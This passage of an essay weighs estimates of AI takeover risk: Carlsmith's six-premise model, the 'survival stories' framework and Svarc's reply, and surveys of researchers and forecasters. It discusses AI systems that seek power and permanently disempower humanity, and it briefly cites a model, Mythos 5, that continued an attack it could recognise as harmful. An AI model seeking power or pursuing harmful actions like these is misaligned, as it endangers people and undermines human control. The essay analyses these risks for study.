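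Neither result concerns doom stories directly, but if a few examples can override millions of words about fairness, they can probably override a lot of science fiction too. What a company rewards late in training may therefore matter more than what novelists and bloggers write. Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorem and has written about self-fulfilling misalignment, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

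The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, one of the best-known doom stories, argues that one more story makes almost no difference among the thousands that already exist. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its practical point holds even if the effect is large. AI companies choose their training data, so they can leave out stories of hostile AI or outweigh them with better ones without anyone having to stop writing about the danger.

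## How likely a takeover is, and what the estimates are worth

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity run from less than half a percent to about 80 percent. Some people reach a figure by multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument, and others state their own judgement. Many of the figures describe different outcomes over different periods, so they conflict less than they appear to.

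### Six premises multiplied

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the takeover argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He has in mind AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

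| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
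| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. He gives the third premise only 40 percent because training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and ordinary tests should catch many failures before release. He is also cautious about the fifth because $1 trillion of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is still very far from humans losing control.

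Changing the probability of one premise can change the total a lot. Raising the third from 40 to 80 percent doubles the total to 10.3 percent, and lowering it to 10 percent reduces the total to 1.3 percent. When Carlsmith used low and high figures for all the premises, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, though he left the six original figures in the paper.

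Anyone redoing the calculation today would probably start with the first two premises, because companies now sell agents and AI systems have outdone the best people at some mathematics. Treating those two premises as certain and keeping the other four figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9 percent. But the other four also need revisiting. The 2026 break-ins make it more plausible that companies will run systems that misbehave, but the angry public reaction makes it more plausible that people will correct them.

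### What multiplying does to an estimate

Multiplying works only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and people find it hard to imagine that they are. Suppose three premises each look 50 percent likely when considered alone. Multiplying gives 12.5 percent. But if all three depend on the same unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control which goals a system learns, they may all be true or all be false. In that case, the probability that all three are true is 50 percent, four times as high.

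The number of premises also affects the estimate, because people hesitate to say they are 99 percent sure of anything. Someone who assigns each premise a 90 percent probability ends up at 59 percent after five premises, 35 percent after ten and 12 percent after twenty. A critic could make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument for it into enough premises.

Carlsmith knew about both problems. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this check is weak, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also treats his result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. People might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point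 or two for cases like that.

The method can inflate the risk just as easily if someone instead lists many things that must all go right for humanity to survive, because multiplying the probabilities of separate steps tends to lower the estimate for whichever outcome a person has divided up.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the ways in which humanity might escape. Their paper *AI Survival Stories* describes four, which Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, summarises before criticising their treatment of one:

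- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems don't destroy humanity because their goals give them no reason to.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because an accident gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. If each story has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each chance is 80 percent, the risk is about 41 percent, and if each is 10 percent, the risk is 1 in 10,000.

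The survival-story estimate, like Carlsmith's, multiplies the chances of the things that have to go wrong for disaster to happen. But Carlsmith has to persuade a sceptic that every step towards disaster is likely, while an optimist answering the survival-story argument has to say exactly what will prevent it.

The risk could be higher or lower than this calculation suggests if the failures are connected. A race between countries could block a ban, leave too little time for alignment research and weaken oversight all at once. If each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of failing and they always fail together, the risk is 50 percent, compared with 6 percent if they fail independently. But one failure can also make another less likely, as when a frightening lapse in oversight leads governments to agree on a ban. If at least one story always held when the others failed, the risk would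 be zero. So knowing the four separate probabilities exactly would not be enough to work out the risk without also knowing how the failures are connected.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the next few thousand years, and they count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. A ban with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any year has about a 96 percent chance of lasting until 2070, Carlsmith's cutoff, but only a 14 percent chance of lasting 2,000 years. Their framework will therefore tend to give higher figures than Carlsmith's, even to someone who agrees with him about AI.

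### Svarc's reply

Of the four stories, Svarc addresses only the one about alignment, and he argues that Cappelen and his co-authors have not seriously challenged it. They say that AI systems will come into conflict with humans because the systems will work for some people at the expense of others. Svarc answers that nation-states do this too, and nobody concludes from that alone that states will destroy humanity. Cappelen and his co-authors would still need to explain how the conflict leads to destruction.

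Svarc makes a similar reply to their use of instrumental convergence. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. The argument requires a much stronger claim, which Svarc says they never defend, that for a wide range of goals an AI system's best option is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity. His objection is close to Gallow's point that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing.

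The remaining dispute is largely about evidence. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, will prevent disaster. They cite a DeepMind spreadsheet of alignment failures, though Svarc points out that half of those cases are older than the technique. They also cite research on goal misgeneralisation, where one example is a model that asks a needless question before doing a sum.

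Svarc is right that asking a needless question is far less serious than causing extinction. But he tries to show only that these arguments leave room for confidence in alignment, not that they give grounds for it, and he accepts that more worrying examples exist. Mythos 5, which carried on with an attack it could recognise as harmful, is a better example than any in his reply. His comparison with states is also limited because a state's leaders would die in the catastrophe they caused, while an AI system might not.

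The risk estimate depends a good deal on who is right about alignment. If each of the other three stories has a 50 percent chance of failing, cutting the chance that alignment fails from 50 to 10 percent reduces the overall risk from about 6 percent to about 1 percent.

### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace, who listed gaps in the takeover argument, also leads a recurring survey of AI researchers. The 2024 round, published in 2026, had 1,580 participants who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Alexander reports that over half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

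That is slightly more worry than in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. In that round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version of the question, which asked for the probability of "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

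The survey question has no date and no reference to a takeover. A researcher who expects terrorists to use AI to make a plague could answer 10 percent without worrying about misalignment at all. The survey therefore measures concern about AI catastrophes in general, and any estimate of takeover risk taken from it is probably too high.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the way the survey asks about extinction encourages alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, but concedes that one earlier write-up was terse.

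Non-response is a more basic problem, since only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. If half of those who answered put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share of everyone contacted who would do so could in theory be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. The true bias is surely much smaller than that range allows, but the answers alone aren't enough to measure it.

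Self-selection can strongly affect these estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered a version of the same question, and their mean estimate was 50.5 percent. They had chosen to attend, but the wording also differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years since the researchers' survey.

### Forecasters and specialists

Knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make someone good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting politics and economics. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI specialists' median was 3 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but barely changed their estimates.

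The low figure now looks less authoritative, because the same superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, and by more than the specialists did. They had put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the specialists had put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. This error doesn't prove their extinction estimate wrong, but anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress ought to raise it.

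Answers also depend heavily on how people are asked to express them. When the institute asked members of the public for odds and gave examples of very rare events, their typical estimate of extinction risk was many thousands of times lower than when it asked for a percentage. Most people plainly don't have a definite number in mind.

Even professionals can mislabel a result. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's newer panel of experts on AI progress, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened, and their average answer was 23 percent. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

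### Personal estimates

Most public estimates come from individuals. Pinker cites two by Scott Alexander, one in five and one in three, and says Alexander has given no dates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alexander collects other estimates, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit.

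| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | About 3% | Human extinction | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| Joe Carlsmith | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | Human extinction | None given |
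| Paul Christiano | 50% | "Doom" | Soon after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone | None given |

Hubinger and Carlsmith give similar figures, but Hubinger's covers ten years and Carlsmith's covered almost fifty. A 10 percent risk per decade, unchanged until 2070, would add up to about 37 percent. Hubinger may not expect the risk to stay constant, since it could be concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes people. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

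Warnings that give no number are even harder to compare. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader will take "meaningful" to mean 2 percent and another 30 percent. Carlsmith gives this ambiguity as his main reason for using numbers, since they let people see where they disagree.

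### Numbers without a track record

Pinker finds such figures hard to believe. He points out that Alexander considers extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison is meant to sound absurd, but a nomination is also easier to forecast from past cases, since one happens every four years, and everyone will learn the result in 2028. There are no earlier AI takeovers on which to base an estimate.

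Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in a 2024 essay. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable past cases or theory, so they rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

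Experience will do little to sort good estimates from bad ones. Suppose one person puts the risk for the next decade at 1 percent and another at 10 percent, and nothing happens. The first gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 90 percent, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. If a takeover does happen, nobody will be in a position to compare the estimates.

Forecasters can at least build a track record on questions about the near future. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on AI's test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results in more detail. Such a record helps in judging Carlsmith's first premise, which is about what AI will be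 able to do, but it helps very little with his fifth, which is about whether people would lose.

The best answer to the objection is that people who decline to give a number still have to decide what to do. As Carlsmith puts it, our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast. Suppose a safety test costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. The test is worth the money if that chance is above 0.2 percent, because half of 0.2 percent of $1 trillion is $1 billion. An official who thinks the test would work but rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance were below 0.2 percent.

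People also form views on policy without agreeing on a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

How precise an estimate must be depends on what the measure costs. The $1 billion measure passes the test even at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which covered only extinction and not smaller disasters. A measure with the same effect that cost $100 billion would be justified only if the chance were above 20 percent. Some estimates are above that figure and others are below it, and none is reliable enough to settle whether the measure is worthwhile, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is hard to answer in that case.
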